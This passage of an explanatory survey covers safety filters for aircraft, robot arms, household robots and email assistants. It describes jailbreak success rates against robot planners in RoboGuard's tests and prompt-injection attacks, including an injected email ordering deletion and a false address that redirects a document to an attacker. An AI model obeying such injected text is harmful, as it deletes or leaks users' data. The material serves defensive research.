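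The aircraft also bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, as λ rose and fell. A steeper change in λ would reduce the bobbing but leave the pilot with less control, so Singletary and colleagues chose not to use one. Near the floor, the filter intervened earlier than necessary. Singletary runs a company that turns this research into commercial safety technology. The paper doesn't compare the company's method with any other, so we can't tell from it whether another filter would have done better on the same flights.

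### Rules that conflict

Guardrails combines several limits by taking the smallest margin, h = minᵢ hᵢ, so the aircraft is safe only if every limit holds. But the aircraft may be unable to satisfy two limits at once, even if it could easily satisfy either one alone.

Suppose the road vehicle is a bus with standing passengers, and a second rule forbids braking harder than 4 m/s². At 30 metres and 20 m/s, the wall rule requires an acceleration of −6 m/s² or less, while the passenger rule requires −4 m/s² or more, so the quadratic program has no solution. The conflict arises because the barrier function assumes that the driver can brake at 8 m/s². With a limit of 4 m/s², the stopping distance is 50 metres, so the filter should have started braking before the bus got that close. Corsi and colleagues' combined shields could conflict in the same way.

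The jet's g-force limit determines how tightly it can turn away from a geofence. A level turn at bank angle φ needs a force of 1/cos φ, in units of g, and has a radius of V²/(g tan φ), where V is the airspeed and g is the acceleration due to gravity. In one test the jet banked to 75 degrees, which requires 3.9 g in a level turn, just below the limit. At 200 m/s, the turning radius is at least 1.05 kilometres with a 4 g limit and 2.35 kilometres with a 2 g limit. An aircraft heading straight for the geofence must begin its turn at least that far away. The simulated backup turn accounts for this distance automatically if it obeys the same g-force limit.

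If the rules still conflict, someone has to decide which one gives way. The designers of Auto GCAS made that decision before the flight by ranking its three requirements.

### When the machine or the weather differs from the model

As with the drone's shield, the guarantee depends on the model being accurate. Suppose the road is wet and the car can brake at only 5 m/s². At 30 metres from the wall, the filter still calculates a margin of 5 metres and commands braking at 6 m/s², but the car needs 40 metres to stop, and it hits the wall at 10 m/s or more.

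The barrier condition offers some protection against small errors. If a disturbance pushes h below zero, −αh becomes positive, so the condition requires h to rise. Ames and colleagues point out that the controller will therefore steer the system back to the safe set. An aircraft that strays above a ceiling can descend again, but the car cannot always recover. With a margin of −2 metres at 20 m/s, the filter would require 8.8 m/s² of braking, and the brakes can supply only 8.

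A designer can allow for disturbances by assuming the worst value in a range, as Hamilton-Jacobi reachability does. If a car's brakes might slow it at anywhere from 5 to 8 m/s², the filter calculates the stopping distance using 5. The car will then be overcautious on a dry road.

Singletary and colleagues left wind out of their model. At 200 m/s, a jet flying straight at a geofence takes about 8 seconds to turn parallel to it at 4 g. A steady 20 m/s wind towards the geofence would carry the jet about 165 metres further in that time. If the jet had started turning at the last possible moment, it would cross the geofence, and the g-force limit would prevent the filter from tightening the turn.

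Auto GCAS adds buffers around the terrain to allow for errors. Pilots can choose between a normal setting and one with smaller buffers for very low flying, which gives less protection but causes fewer needless recoveries. Larger buffers cannot help if the instruments fail. With a faulty navigation system, Auto GCAS could pull the aircraft towards the ground, so it monitors the equipment it depends on and stays inactive when any of it fails, leaving the pilot without its protection.

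## A robot arm that predicts failures with a learned world model

Guardrails could simulate the jet's escape because its designers had equations for how the aircraft flies and a number for every limit. Nobody has usable equations for sweets sliding in an open bag, and "don't spill them" is not a limit on anything that a robot arm measures directly. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) presents a safety filter for such rules. The filter learns from camera images what a spill looks like and which movements cause one, and it overrides the arm's controller, human or machine, before the sweets fall out.

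### From images to a safety value

The filter uses a learned world model with two parts. An encoder turns the latest camera images and the arm's position readings into a latent state z, a long list of numbers that describes the situation. A transition network predicts the next latent state z′ from z and an action. MuZero's hidden states play a similar role, but this world model learns to predict future images or their features, so its latent states should keep more of what the cameras record.

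The safety rule comes from a failure classifier l, not from the world model. This small network gives each latent state a margin, which is positive if the situation is safe and negative if a failure has already happened. People label images from past runs as safe or failed, and training pushes the margins of safe images above a constant δ and those of failures below −δ. The labelers decide what counts as a failure, without having to define a spill in terms of positions or angles.

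The classifier scores only the present moment. To look ahead, the filter uses

V(z) = min{ l(z), maxₐ V(z′) }.

This is the same reachability calculation as for the aircraft, but without an opponent, so a negative V(z) means that the robot will fail whatever it does. In one simulated test the latent state had 544 numbers, and a grid with only two values for each would have 2⁵⁴⁴ points, too many to compute. Nakamura and colleagues therefore trained one neural network to approximate V and another to choose the action with the highest V. They trained both entirely on the world model's predictions, so the robot did not have to cause any more spills.

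At run time, the filter predicts the state that a proposed action would lead to. If that state's value is above a threshold ε, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise the filter substitutes the safety network's action, as a post-shield would. In theory ε can be zero, but the researchers set it to 0.4 for a simulated arm and 0.3 for a real one to allow for errors.

### Three states and one wrong score

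Suppose the bag can be in three states, A, B and C. From A, the arm can leave the bag where it is or jerk it up, which leads to B. B always leads to C, and C never changes.

| State | Situation | Margin l | V | V if the classifier scores C at +0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The bag lies on the table | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| B | The bag is moving up fast, with the sweets still inside | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.1 |
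| C | The sweets are on the table | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.1 |

The value of B is min(0.5, −0.2) = −0.2, so the filter bans the jerk that leads from A to B, even though nothing has spilled in B and the classifier scores B as safe.

In the last column, the classifier wrongly gives the spill a margin of +0.1. The value of B becomes min(0.5, 0.1) = 0.1, so a threshold of zero no longer blocks the jerk. The recursion and the predicted movement of the bag are unchanged. A threshold of 0.3 would still block the jerk, but not if the classifier scored the spill at 0.4.

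Training adds another source of error. So that the learning settles on one answer, Nakamura and colleagues use a discounted version,

V(z) = (1 − γ) l(z) + γ min{ l(z), maxₐ V(z′) },

where γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.9, the value of B is 0.05 − 0.18 = −0.13, which is still negative. But if a chain of states, each with a margin of 0.5, led inevitably to the spill, the state four steps before it would have a value of about +0.04. The discount makes distant failures look less serious, so γ has to be close to 1 if the robot needs to see far ahead.

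### A simulated car, a stack of blocks and a bag of Skittles

The researchers began with a problem they could solve exactly. A simulated car moves at 1 m/s, can go straight or turn left or right, and must avoid a round obstacle. The filter learned from 2,000 runs of random driving, recorded as small images with the car's heading. Compared with the exact solution, it wrongly marked 0.3 percent of all states as safe and 2.1 percent as unsafe. From 250 starting states where escape was possible, its safety network avoided the obstacle in 240. A filter given the car's true position avoided it in 246.

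They also trained a world model on runs in which the car never turned right. The resulting filter marked states as unsafe if only a right turn could avoid the obstacle. Missing data made the filter too cautious here, but not cautious enough in other tests.

In a harder simulation, a robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It was allowed to touch, push and tilt the red blocks but not knock them over. The table gives the results of 50 attempts with each controller. The risk filter uses the same world model and classifier but estimates the probability of a future violation.

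| Controller | Lifted the block safely | Knocked over a red block | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, trained with a penalty for knocking blocks over | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| Risk filter, threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| Risk filter, threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

In one recorded failure, V was already negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, but the classifier detected nothing until they lay flat at step 28. The filter therefore looks ahead, but the arm still knocked over a block in 10 of 50 attempts with it, compared with 18 without it.

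The last test used a real arm and an open bag of Skittles. The researchers recorded 1,300 runs for the world model. In 1,000 of them the arm moved at random, in 150 it lifted the bag cleanly, and in 150 it spilled the sweets. They labelled the spills by hand. When a person steering the arm pulled the closed end of the bag up sharply, the filter stopped the movement. It slowed side-to-side movements without stopping them, and it did not intervene when the person lifted the bag by its open end.

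The researchers also filtered two automatic controllers. One had learned from people lifting the bag by the wrong end while it was secretly sealed, so it had never seen the sweets spill. It spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it. Three of those four spills were a single Skittle. The other controller had learned good technique and dropped one Skittle in 15 runs, with or without the filter. The samples are small, but the drop from 11 spills to 4 is large, and the filter did not hinder the competent controller.

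The same filter also worked on Skittles bags of other colours and on a table with a black cloth. It failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bags, which are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the encoder represented the new bags much like the Skittles bags, while the transition network had no training data on how a stiffer bag moves.

The filter can protect only against outcomes that the world model can predict, so someone has to record failures first. Failures with sweets do little harm, but recording 150 failures of a robot that carries hot oil would be dangerous. The designers of the drone's shield didn't need recorded crashes because they wrote the model themselves. Nakamura and colleagues also say that their method lacks formal assurances, because the world model, the classifier and the estimate of V can each be wrong.

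### Sampling imagined futures

*Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) describes another method, which uses a learned world model to estimate risk directly and shields an agent while it is still learning its task. At each step, the program simulates many n-step futures in which the agent keeps following its current policy, then calculates the share that never break the safety rule. If the share is too low, a backup policy chooses the next action. The backup policy is trained on a penalty for breaking the rule instead of the task's reward.

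The latent safety filter measures whether any actions could still avoid failure, while this shield estimates how often the agent's own behaviour would break the rule. The shield may therefore take control from a reckless agent that still has plenty of time to avoid failure.

The shield's guarantee concerns the accuracy of the estimate. With a perfect model of the environment, the estimated share is within ε of the true probability, with confidence 1 − δ, if the number of simulated futures is at least

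m = (1/2ε²) ln(2/δ).

For ε = 0.05 and 95 percent confidence (δ = 0.05), that is 738 futures. With a learned model, the number rises to (2/ε²) ln(2/δ), or 2,952. The model must also be accurate enough that, in every state, the probability it gives to any set of next states is wrong by at most ε/n, which is 0.25 percentage points for 20 steps.

Goodall and Belardinelli call this a strong assumption, and say that it may only need to hold for states that matter to safety. For environments with a finite number of states, they calculate how much experience would be enough to satisfy it. On the drone's grid of 36 cells and four actions, their formula gives a worst-case figure of about 1.8 billion tries of each action in each cell. A model may become accurate with much less data, but the agent cannot verify that it has. Even a shield that meets every condition depends on a backup policy, which must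 be learned before it can protect the agent.

In a set of Atari games, the shielded agents broke the safety rules much less often during training than agents using other safety-aware methods, and in some games they also scored higher. Goodall and Belardinelli (2024), in *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments*, then applied the shield to Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks with continuous actions. At first the agents' scores varied widely. The researchers think this happened because the task policy would steer towards a goal through an unsafe area, the backup policy would brake, and the task policy would steer the same way again.

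Penalising the task policy for unsafe behaviour made training more stable, as it did for Krasowski and colleagues. The improved version broke the rules far less often than other safety-aware methods and still performed well on the tasks. These tests support using the shield to reduce violations, but they don't show that it rules them out.

### Why a hard search finds the model's errors

The recursion for V takes the highest value over all actions. This did no harm on the drone's grid, where the model was exact, but with a learned model it tends to select actions that the model wrongly rates as safe. Suppose every action in state B leads to a spill, and the world model independently misjudges each one as safe with probability 0.02. With one action, B looks safe 2 percent of the time. With 100, the chance that at least one looks safe is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 percent. This happens even if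 the model's errors aren't biased towards optimism, because the maximum picks out the optimistic ones. The safety network also learns to choose the misjudged action as its escape.

A separate planner that proposes actions can cause the same problem. If it keeps trying plans until one passes the filter, it will eventually find a plan that the filter accepts by mistake. A wide search also reaches situations missing from the world model's training data, where errors are likely to be largest. A planner built to find unusual solutions lacks the protection that MuZero's search has. This also matters for proposals to check a general AI's plans against a world model.

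Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) give an example with the simulated car in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*. The car has to avoid a circle and a rectangle, but it never entered the rectangle in any training run. When the world model predicted what would happen if the car drove into the rectangle, the predicted car jumped to a safe place elsewhere on the map. A filter trained on such predictions treats the rectangle as an escape route, so it may also fail to keep the car from hitting the circle.

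### Treating the unfamiliar as unsafe

Seo and colleagues repair this by making unfamiliar situations count as failures. They train several extra networks to predict the next latent state, each from a different random starting point. The networks tend to agree where they had plenty of data and to disagree elsewhere, so the amount of disagreement u shows how unfamiliar a step is. The new margin is

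min{ l(z), κ(ε − u) },

where ε is now the highest disagreement allowed and κ is a positive constant. In the three-state example, suppose the model wrongly predicts that some action leads from B back to A. The old recursion would give B a value of 0.5. With κ = 1, ε = 1 and a disagreement of 1.5, the imagined return has a margin of −0.5, so B becomes unsafe again.

The researchers choose the threshold ε using recorded runs kept out of training, so that a new run of the same kind will seldom exceed it. This procedure, called conformal prediction, limits how often the filter raises a false alarm in familiar situations, but it does not guarantee that the filter will detect an unfamiliar one.

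In simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without the top one falling off. Over 1,000 starting positions, the arm failed 41 percent of the time with no filter, 30 percent with the original latent filter and 20 percent with the new one. The share of attempts that ended safely but unfinished rose from 1 to 8 percent. The new filter intervened in about 38 percent of steps, compared with 7 percent for the original. On a real arm playing Jenga, the new filter prevented more collapses than the original when the researchers replayed 50 runs that had toppled the tower.

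### When the networks agree on a wrong prediction

Disagreement between the networks is a poor warning if they all make the same mistake. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, added a slippery zone to the car simulation, where the car moves 1.5 times as fast as it did in training. The networks' predictions barely differed inside the zone, so Seo and colleagues' filter did not react and the car crashed.

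Cao and Bansal instead compare each predicted latent state with the one that the encoder produces from the next real image. The distance between them is the model's error at that step. They calculate a radius from recent errors, and the filter uses the lowest V it can find within that radius of the next prediction. For example, if the predicted state has a value of 0.4 but a state within the radius has a value of −0.1, the filter intervenes.

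The radius is a percentile of past errors, initially the 80th. The percentile rises by 4 points each time an error exceeds the radius and falls by 1 point otherwise. A cap stops the radius from growing to include states that make no physical sense. Until there are enough errors to calculate a percentile, the filter uses the cap, so it starts out cautious.

The researchers tested four filters on a real arm that tips a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. With each filter, they replayed 20 runs that had failed and 20 that had succeeded under each of three conditions, for a total of 480 runs. All four filters rescued many of the failed runs under normal conditions. When the arm threw the tomato suddenly, the original latent filter rescued hardly any, while the new filter and Seo and colleagues' version still worked. When the images reached the world model ten steps late, the best of the older filters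 rescued half as many runs as the new one.

In a simulation with changed conditions, however, Seo and colleagues' filter had the fewest failures. It also often stalled the arm because it classified ordinary situations as unfamiliar. Which filter is better therefore depends on how serious a stall is.

Cao and Bansal prove a limit on how often the model's error exceeds the radius, if the new run resembles the runs they used to set the cap. A robot could stay within that limit and still drop the tomato, and they say that their method gives no formal safety guarantee. The method can also become more cautious only after a prediction has gone wrong. The car in the slippery zone had time to react, but a robot would not if the first thing it failed to predict was the accident itself.

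### What the latent state leaves out

All these filters rely on an encoder's output. If the encoder gives the same latent state to a safe situation and a dangerous one, no filter can treat them differently, however good its classifier is. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) shows that this happens in a simulated maze, where a planner pushes a ball towards a goal and one extra block sits in a random place. The block is visible in the camera images but doesn't appear in the ball's position and speed.

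The researchers created 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same push was safe in one and caused a collision in the other. A filter that used the planner's latent state made the same decision for both scenes in every pair, refusing the push in 484 pairs and allowing it in 116.

To measure how cautious a latent state forces a filter to be, they group similar latent states and actions into cells. If a cell contains 30 safe pushes and one collision, a filter that makes one decision per cell can block the collision only by also refusing the 30 safe pushes. The overlap is the share of all safe pushes that lie in cells that also contain a collision. They prove that such a filter must refuse at least that share to block every recorded collision.

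The researchers compared three places to add the safety labels. In each design, they set the threshold so that the filter accepted about 2 percent of dangerous pushes.

| Where the safety labels enter | Overlap | Scene pairs told apart | Block collisions accepted | Safe pushes refused | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A classifier added to the finished world model | 96–97% | 0% | 15.3% | 30.2% | 39% |
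| The training of the world model itself | 94–96% | 10% | 11.6% | 31.8% | 32% |
| A separate encoder trained only on safety | 44–46% | 86% | 2.9% | 16.1% | 72% |

Without a filter, the planner also reached 72 percent of its goals, but 48 percent of all its runs ended in a collision, compared with 7 percent with the separate encoder. That encoder worked because it did not have to keep everything that helps predict the next state. It cannot recover anything the camera does not show.

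The 2 percent limit is an average over all dangerous pushes. Most were collisions with walls, which the first filter could detect from the ball's position, so it met the limit even though it accepted 15 percent of collisions with the block. The guarantee also assumes that dangerous pushes during use resemble those in the calibration data, which came from random actions. A planner doesn't choose its pushes at random, and Mootz and colleagues leave that case to future work. Their results come from one maze and one world model, so the size of the advantage may differ on other tasks.

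### A rule given as a picture

The Skittles filter enforces one rule, and a new rule would normally need a new classifier and a new V. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user set the rule at run time with an image of the outcome to avoid. If the user shows the robot a picture of sweets in the left corner of the table, the filter stops it from sweeping sweets there. Another picture can make the left corner the goal and forbid the right one.

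The encoder turns the picture into a latent state z_c, and the margin depends on how similar the current state is to z_c. Comparing raw latent states works poorly, so the researchers train another network, the projector, to make similarity reflect what matters for the task. They then train V with pictures drawn at random from the world model's data, so that it learns to avoid any of them. People label pairs of images as similar or not, and the researchers use these labels to set how close the robot may come to the forbidden outcome.

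In the car simulation, with 50 different pictures, the filter classified 94.2 percent of states correctly, averaged over safe and unsafe states. A filter trained for a single fixed rule classified 96.5 percent correctly, and a version without the projector 75.5 percent. On a real arm sweeping objects across a table, the researchers compared the full filter with three fixed filters, each trained for one region. When the picture showed a region between two of the trained ones, the full filter detected the danger and the fixed filters did not.

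Agrawal and colleagues assume that the picture resembles the images used to train the world model. The picture also doesn't show which of its features the user objects to. In the sweeping test, the projector learned similarity from the objects' positions, so a photograph of a broken cup would probably act as a rule about where cups may stand, and the robot could still break one somewhere else.

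## A household robot that chooses from a fixed list of skills

The latent safety filters check an arm's movements one at a time. A kitchen robot also has to choose its next job, such as fetching a sponge or opening a drawer. A language model can choose one from an ordinary request, but it may choose one the robot can't do. If someone asks for help with a spilled drink, for example, the model may choose vacuuming when the kitchen has no vacuum cleaner.

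*Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) avoids this with a system called SayCan. The model only scores the names of skills on a fixed list, such as "pick up the sponge", instead of writing the plan freely.

### Two scores for every skill

A language model can calculate how probable any given phrase is as the continuation of a text. SayCan uses this to score each skill's name as the next step in carrying out the user's request. A second score, from a learned value function, estimates the chance that the robot can complete the skill from its present situation. The robot carries out the skill with the highest product:

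p(skill's name | request, steps so far) × p(success | present state, skill).

Here is how the first step might look after a spill, with made-up scores:

| Skill | Language model's score | Chance of success now | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.050 |
| Find a sponge | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.360 |
| Find an apple | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.045 |
| Done | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.005 |

With the language model's scores alone, the robot would try to pick up a sponge that isn't in front of it. The value function lowers that skill's score, so the robot looks for a sponge first. SayCan then adds this step to the text and scores the whole list again, repeating until "done" has the highest product of the two scores.

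Ahn and colleagues proposed 551 skills involving 17 objects, and let the planner use only those that worked reliably and combined well. They tested the robot on 101 instructions. In a copy of an office kitchen where the robot had trained, it chose a suitable plan for 84 percent of them and carried out 74 percent. In the real kitchen, the figures were 81 and 60 percent. Without the value function, it planned correctly 67 percent of the time. The value function helped most on 11 instructions that depended on where the robot was or what it was holding, raising the share of correct plans from 18 to 64 percent.

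Three people judged whether each plan would achieve the request, so these figures measure competence, not safety. The value function doesn't measure safety either. It would give a high score to switching on a stove with a cloth on it, because the robot would probably succeed in switching it on.

### What has no name cannot be planned

SayCan builds every plan from a fixed list of skills, so it cannot choose an action outside the list, whatever the user asks for and however the language model interprets the request. If no skill involves a knife, even a user who tricks the model cannot get a plan that uses one. This guarantee is stronger than one that depends on the model refusing, because nobody has to recognise the request as dangerous.

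A fixed list of skills guarantees only that the robot won't plan an action that isn't on the list. SayCan's planner left out the skill "knock object over" because long tasks rarely need it. The robot therefore couldn't plan to knock over a bottle, but its arm could still knock one over while reaching for an apple.

### Permitted skills, forbidden result

Suppose a kitchen robot has the skills "pick up the cloth", "put the cloth on the stove" and "switch on the stove". Each skill is harmless on its own. A user asks the robot to clear the table and then heat some water. The robot moves the cloth from the table to the nearest free surface, which is the stove, and later switches the stove on with the cloth still there, which could start a fire.

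Removing any of the three skills would prevent this fire, but would also prevent useful work. Without the last one, the robot can't cook. Approving the skills one by one wouldn't catch the danger, because it comes from the combination. With 551 skills, there are 303,601 sequences of two and about 167 million sequences of three. Most are pointless or impossible, but nobody could review them all by hand.

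The robot may not have created the hazard. *Safe Task Planning with Long-Term Graph Memory for Embodied Agents* (2026) describes a test in which a real robot has to heat vegetables on a stove, and a cardboard box must be away from the stove before the robot switches the stove on. A rule that checked only the robot's own past actions would miss a box that was already there.

The language model may know about such hazards from training text about kitchens, but without a rule it may still include a dangerous step in a long plan. *CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, giving each a perfect written description of the scene so that it did not have to recognise anything in an image. The best models identified more than 90 percent of unsafe actions when they judged one action at a time. When the models had to plan 243 household tasks, in scenes with 12 potential hazards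 on average, the best model completed 78 percent of the tasks safely and every other model completed less than 65 percent safely.

### A rule that follows the whole sequence

The cloth and the stove need a rule about their combined state, which linear temporal logic can express:

always ¬(on(cloth, stove) ∧ switched-on(stove)).

A monitor can predict the state after each proposed skill and reject any skill that would break the rule:

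| Proposed skill | Cloth on stove afterwards | Stove on afterwards | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the cloth | No | No | Allow |
| Put the cloth on the stove | Yes | No | Allow |
| Switch on the stove | Yes | Yes | Reject |
| Pick up the cloth | No | No | Allow |
| Switch on the stove | No | Yes | Allow |
| Put the cloth on the stove | Yes | Yes | Reject |

The monitor allows the same skills at some times and rejects them at others, which a fixed list cannot do. Its rule is an effect constraint, like Weld and Etzioni's rule about files, so it would also apply to a new skill that put the cloth on the stove, whatever the skill was called.

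Yang, Raman and colleagues (2023) built a monitor of this kind for robots directed by language models in *Plug in the Safety Chip*. A person writes the rules in English, a language model translates them into temporal logic, and an expert checks the formulas. The program then combines the formulas into one automaton, like the one in the water tank's shield. A rule such as "don't go to the bedside table before going to the bookshelf" needs an automaton because the robot's current position doesn't show where it has been.

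Whenever the language model proposes a skill, the monitor advances the automaton by one step. If the result breaks a rule, the monitor removes the skill, and a language model explains the violation in response to a separate prompt. The planner receives the explanation and tries again. Yang and colleagues added the explanation because blocking a skill doesn't change the model's preferences, so without an explanation the model would probably propose something similar.

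In one task, a robot had to deliver a book to a bookshelf under ten rules. The monitor stopped it from going to the bedside table too early, and from picking up the book before turning on the coffee machine. Some rules required later actions, such as visiting the television after shelving the book, and the monitor kept the robot from finishing until it had done them. The job took 17 actions, compared with 5 in the example the model was given to copy.

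They tested the system on 20 tasks in VirtualHome, a household simulator, with one to five rules at a time. One set of rules was only about the order in which the robot visited four rooms, and the other also covered objects:

| Planner | Rooms: tasks completed | Rooms: runs without a violation | Objects: tasks completed | Objects: runs without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model not told the rules | 90% | 38% | 94% | 30% |
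| Language model told the rules in English | 100% | 56% | 100% | 56% |
| Monitor with unchecked formulas | 76% | 84% | 88% | 94% |
| Monitor with formulas checked by experts | 98% | 100% | 98% | 100% |

The design nearly guaranteed the 100 percent figures. The simulator supplied the exact state of every object, so a monitor with correct formulas should catch every violation. The third row is more informative, because it shows that mistranslated rules both let violations through and stopped the robot from finishing tasks. The setup also favored high completion rates, since every task was possible under its rules and the model had an example with the exact sequence of actions for the unrestricted task. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) cites another study of household agents in which monitoring reduced unsafe actions by 65 percent.

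The monitor checks that the automaton can still reach an acceptable final state, but not whether the robot can carry out the necessary steps in the house. Two of the ten rules in the book example were that the robot may visit the hallway at most three times, and that it must put the mail on the office table after shelving the book. If the only route to the office passed through the hallway, the robot could use up its three visits and then be unable to deliver the mail. A shield like the drone's, computed from a model of the building, would detect this before the last visit.

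### Writing the rules on the spot

Someone has to think of the cloth before a rule can mention it. A rule about all flammable objects would also cover paper towels. *SafeManip* (2026) describes a set of rules like this, which apply to new objects based on their properties, but someone still has to record that an object is flammable.

In *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025) describe RoboGuard, a system in which a language model writes detailed safety rules while the robot works. It starts with three general rules: respect privacy, don't physically harm anyone, and avoid hazardous areas. The robot maintains a map of the places and objects around it. The rule-writing model, which is separate from the one controlling the robot, uses this map to turn the general rules into temporal logic for the current scene. If a person appears, for example, it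 adds a rule against driving into them. This model doesn't receive the user's instructions, so a malicious user cannot manipulate it directly.

An ordinary program then compares the planner's proposal with the formulas. It passes the plan on if the plan satisfies them, and otherwise substitutes behaviour that does. Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the result always obeys the formulas, whatever the planner proposed, though the proof doesn't cover whether the formulas are the right ones.

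They tested RoboGuard in simulation with a wheeled robot and 70 harmful requests, including finding a weapon and blocking an emergency exit. To get past the planner's own safety training, they used jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model do what it would normally refuse:

| Request | Unsafe plans without RoboGuard | Unsafe plans with RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
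| Request inside a standard jailbreak text | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| Jailbreak generated by an algorithm | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| Jailbreak by an attacker who can see RoboGuard's internal state | not tested | 5.2% |

On a real robot, the generated jailbreaks worked every time without RoboGuard and never with it. The robot completed all ten safe tasks both with and without RoboGuard, but these only involved finding objects and inspecting harmless areas, so they don't show how often RoboGuard would block a safe task that resembles a dangerous one.

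The remaining failures came from the second model's formulas. In some tests, the model had to recognise that a hammer could be a weapon as well as a tool. When the researchers stopped it from reasoning step by step before writing the formulas, the success rate of the generated jailbreaks rose from 4.3 to 12.8 percent in the office tests. Because a model writes the formulas, RoboGuard can respond to a hazard that nobody listed in advance, but no expert checks them before they take effect. RoboGuard also needs an accurate map, because it can't write a rule about a person the robot hasn't detected.

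### Jobs that are not on the list

SayCan responded to a spill by bringing the person a sponge. It could pick things up, put them down and move around, but it could not wipe, so the person had to clean up. Adding a skill takes work. To train the robot's movements, people recorded 68,000 demonstrations with ten robots over 11 months. When Ahn and colleagues added skills for using drawers, the system planned all 21 test requests correctly, but the robot completed only 33 percent of them because it often failed to open or close the drawer properly.

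A robot can go beyond a fixed list of skills by writing programs. In *Code as Policies* (2022), a language model writes short robot programs that combine basic commands, along with any functions they need but don't yet have. Later robots can keep the code they write. In a study that *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) describes, a model succeeded on 45.2 percent of attempts at nine new simulated tasks without any earlier code to consult. It succeeded on 57.0 percent with code improved through earlier trials, but on only 41.5 percent with the original version of that code.

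If the robot can write its own programs, even from a fixed list of basic commands, leaving "put the cloth on the stove" off its list of skills no longer prevents the act, because a program can move the gripper over the stove and open it. The rule about the cloth and the stove still applies, since it concerns the result, but the monitor has to check it after every basic command. If it checks only when a program ends, the cloth may already be burning. To block the program in advance, the monitor would need to predict what the program does, and a skill the robot has just written comes with no reliable description of its effects.

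Yang and colleagues included Code as Policies in a test on a real robot with up to ten rules. It followed every rule in 55 percent of runs, while the monitored planner, which chose one skill at a time, did so in all of them. The researchers found it hard to give corrections between steps to a system that writes programs.

Some newer systems test a skill before adding it to the library. *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) describes one that accepts a skill only if it works from starting positions that weren't used in training. A skill that reliably switches on the stove would pass this test, because the test doesn't check what might be on the stove when the robot uses the skill. The paper also warns that robots that edit their own skills can make them worse.

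General-purpose models can also control robot arms directly. In *LEASH*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested six of the newest on 92 simulated and 13 physical tasks and found harm rates between 9 and 77 percent, counting near misses such as carrying a knife over someone's hand. Their remedy, also called LEASH, uses a fast model to score the safety of the request, each proposed action, and irreversible steps such as opening the gripper, and blocks anything that scores below a threshold. LEASH reduced harm for all six models, and four of them caused none in the physical tests, although 13 tasks are too few to rule out occasional failures.

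LEASH needs no list of skills and no formulas, but its protection depends on the scoring model's judgement. Its memory is also shorter than an automaton's. In one test task, the robot moves a pan that has been on the heat, and the user then asks the robot to hand them the pan. An automaton can keep a record that the pan is hot for as long as the rule requires. LEASH checks each action using the current camera images and the last five actions, and a hot pan can look exactly like a cold one.

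## An email assistant whose plan is fixed before it reads the emails

An email assistant reads text from strangers, and that text can contain instructions. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) gives the example of an email that tells the assistant to delete all the user's emails. If the user then asks for a summary of new messages, the language model receives the request and the email as one stream of text, and it may delete the emails. Willison named this attack prompt injection, and he knows of no reliable way to make a model obey instructions in one part of its input and ignore them in another.

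*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduced CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system that limits the damage from prompt injections by writing the whole plan before it reads any emails.

### One request, two models

Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, discusses one of the system's examples. A user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and adds that Bob's address and the name of the document are in the meeting notes. CaMeL divides the work between two language models and an ordinary program:

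- The planner sees the user's request and a description of the tools, but never the notes. It writes a short program in a restricted version of Python.
- The reader extracts information from the notes. It has no tools, so it can't send or delete anything.
- The interpreter runs the planner's program line by line and makes every tool call.

For this request, the program could look like this:

```
notes    = find_meeting_notes()
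address  = ask_reader("Find Bob's email address", notes)
title    = ask_reader("Find the document Bob asked for", notes)
document = fetch_document(title)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

Suppose an attacker has added a line to the notes telling the assistant to delete every file on the drive. The planner never receives that line. The reader does, but it can only return an answer for the interpreter to store, and the interpreter keeps following a program that contains no deletion. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), which analyses designs like this one with machine-checked definitions, shows that an injection can't add a call and can only make an answer wrong.

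### Fixed actions, open arguments

An attack can succeed by changing only the reader's answer. If the attacker's line gives a false address for Bob, the reader may return it, and the program will send the document to the attacker, even though the planner chose every call. Willison proposed the split between a planner and a reader in 2023, and he credits Debenedetti and colleagues with finding this flaw in it.

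The household robot SayCan avoided this problem because each skill on its list, such as "pick up the sponge", named both the act and the object. An email tool has one name and several blanks, called arguments, which the assistant fills in for each call. A single domain has about 141 trillion possible addresses with ten-letter names, and the message can be any text. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) describes how a finite set of action types becomes an infinite set of actions once the arguments can take unlimited values.

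*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that commits in advance to using only `find` and `mv`, the Unix commands for finding and moving files. Injected text could still make it search for sensitive files and move them to a public network drive.

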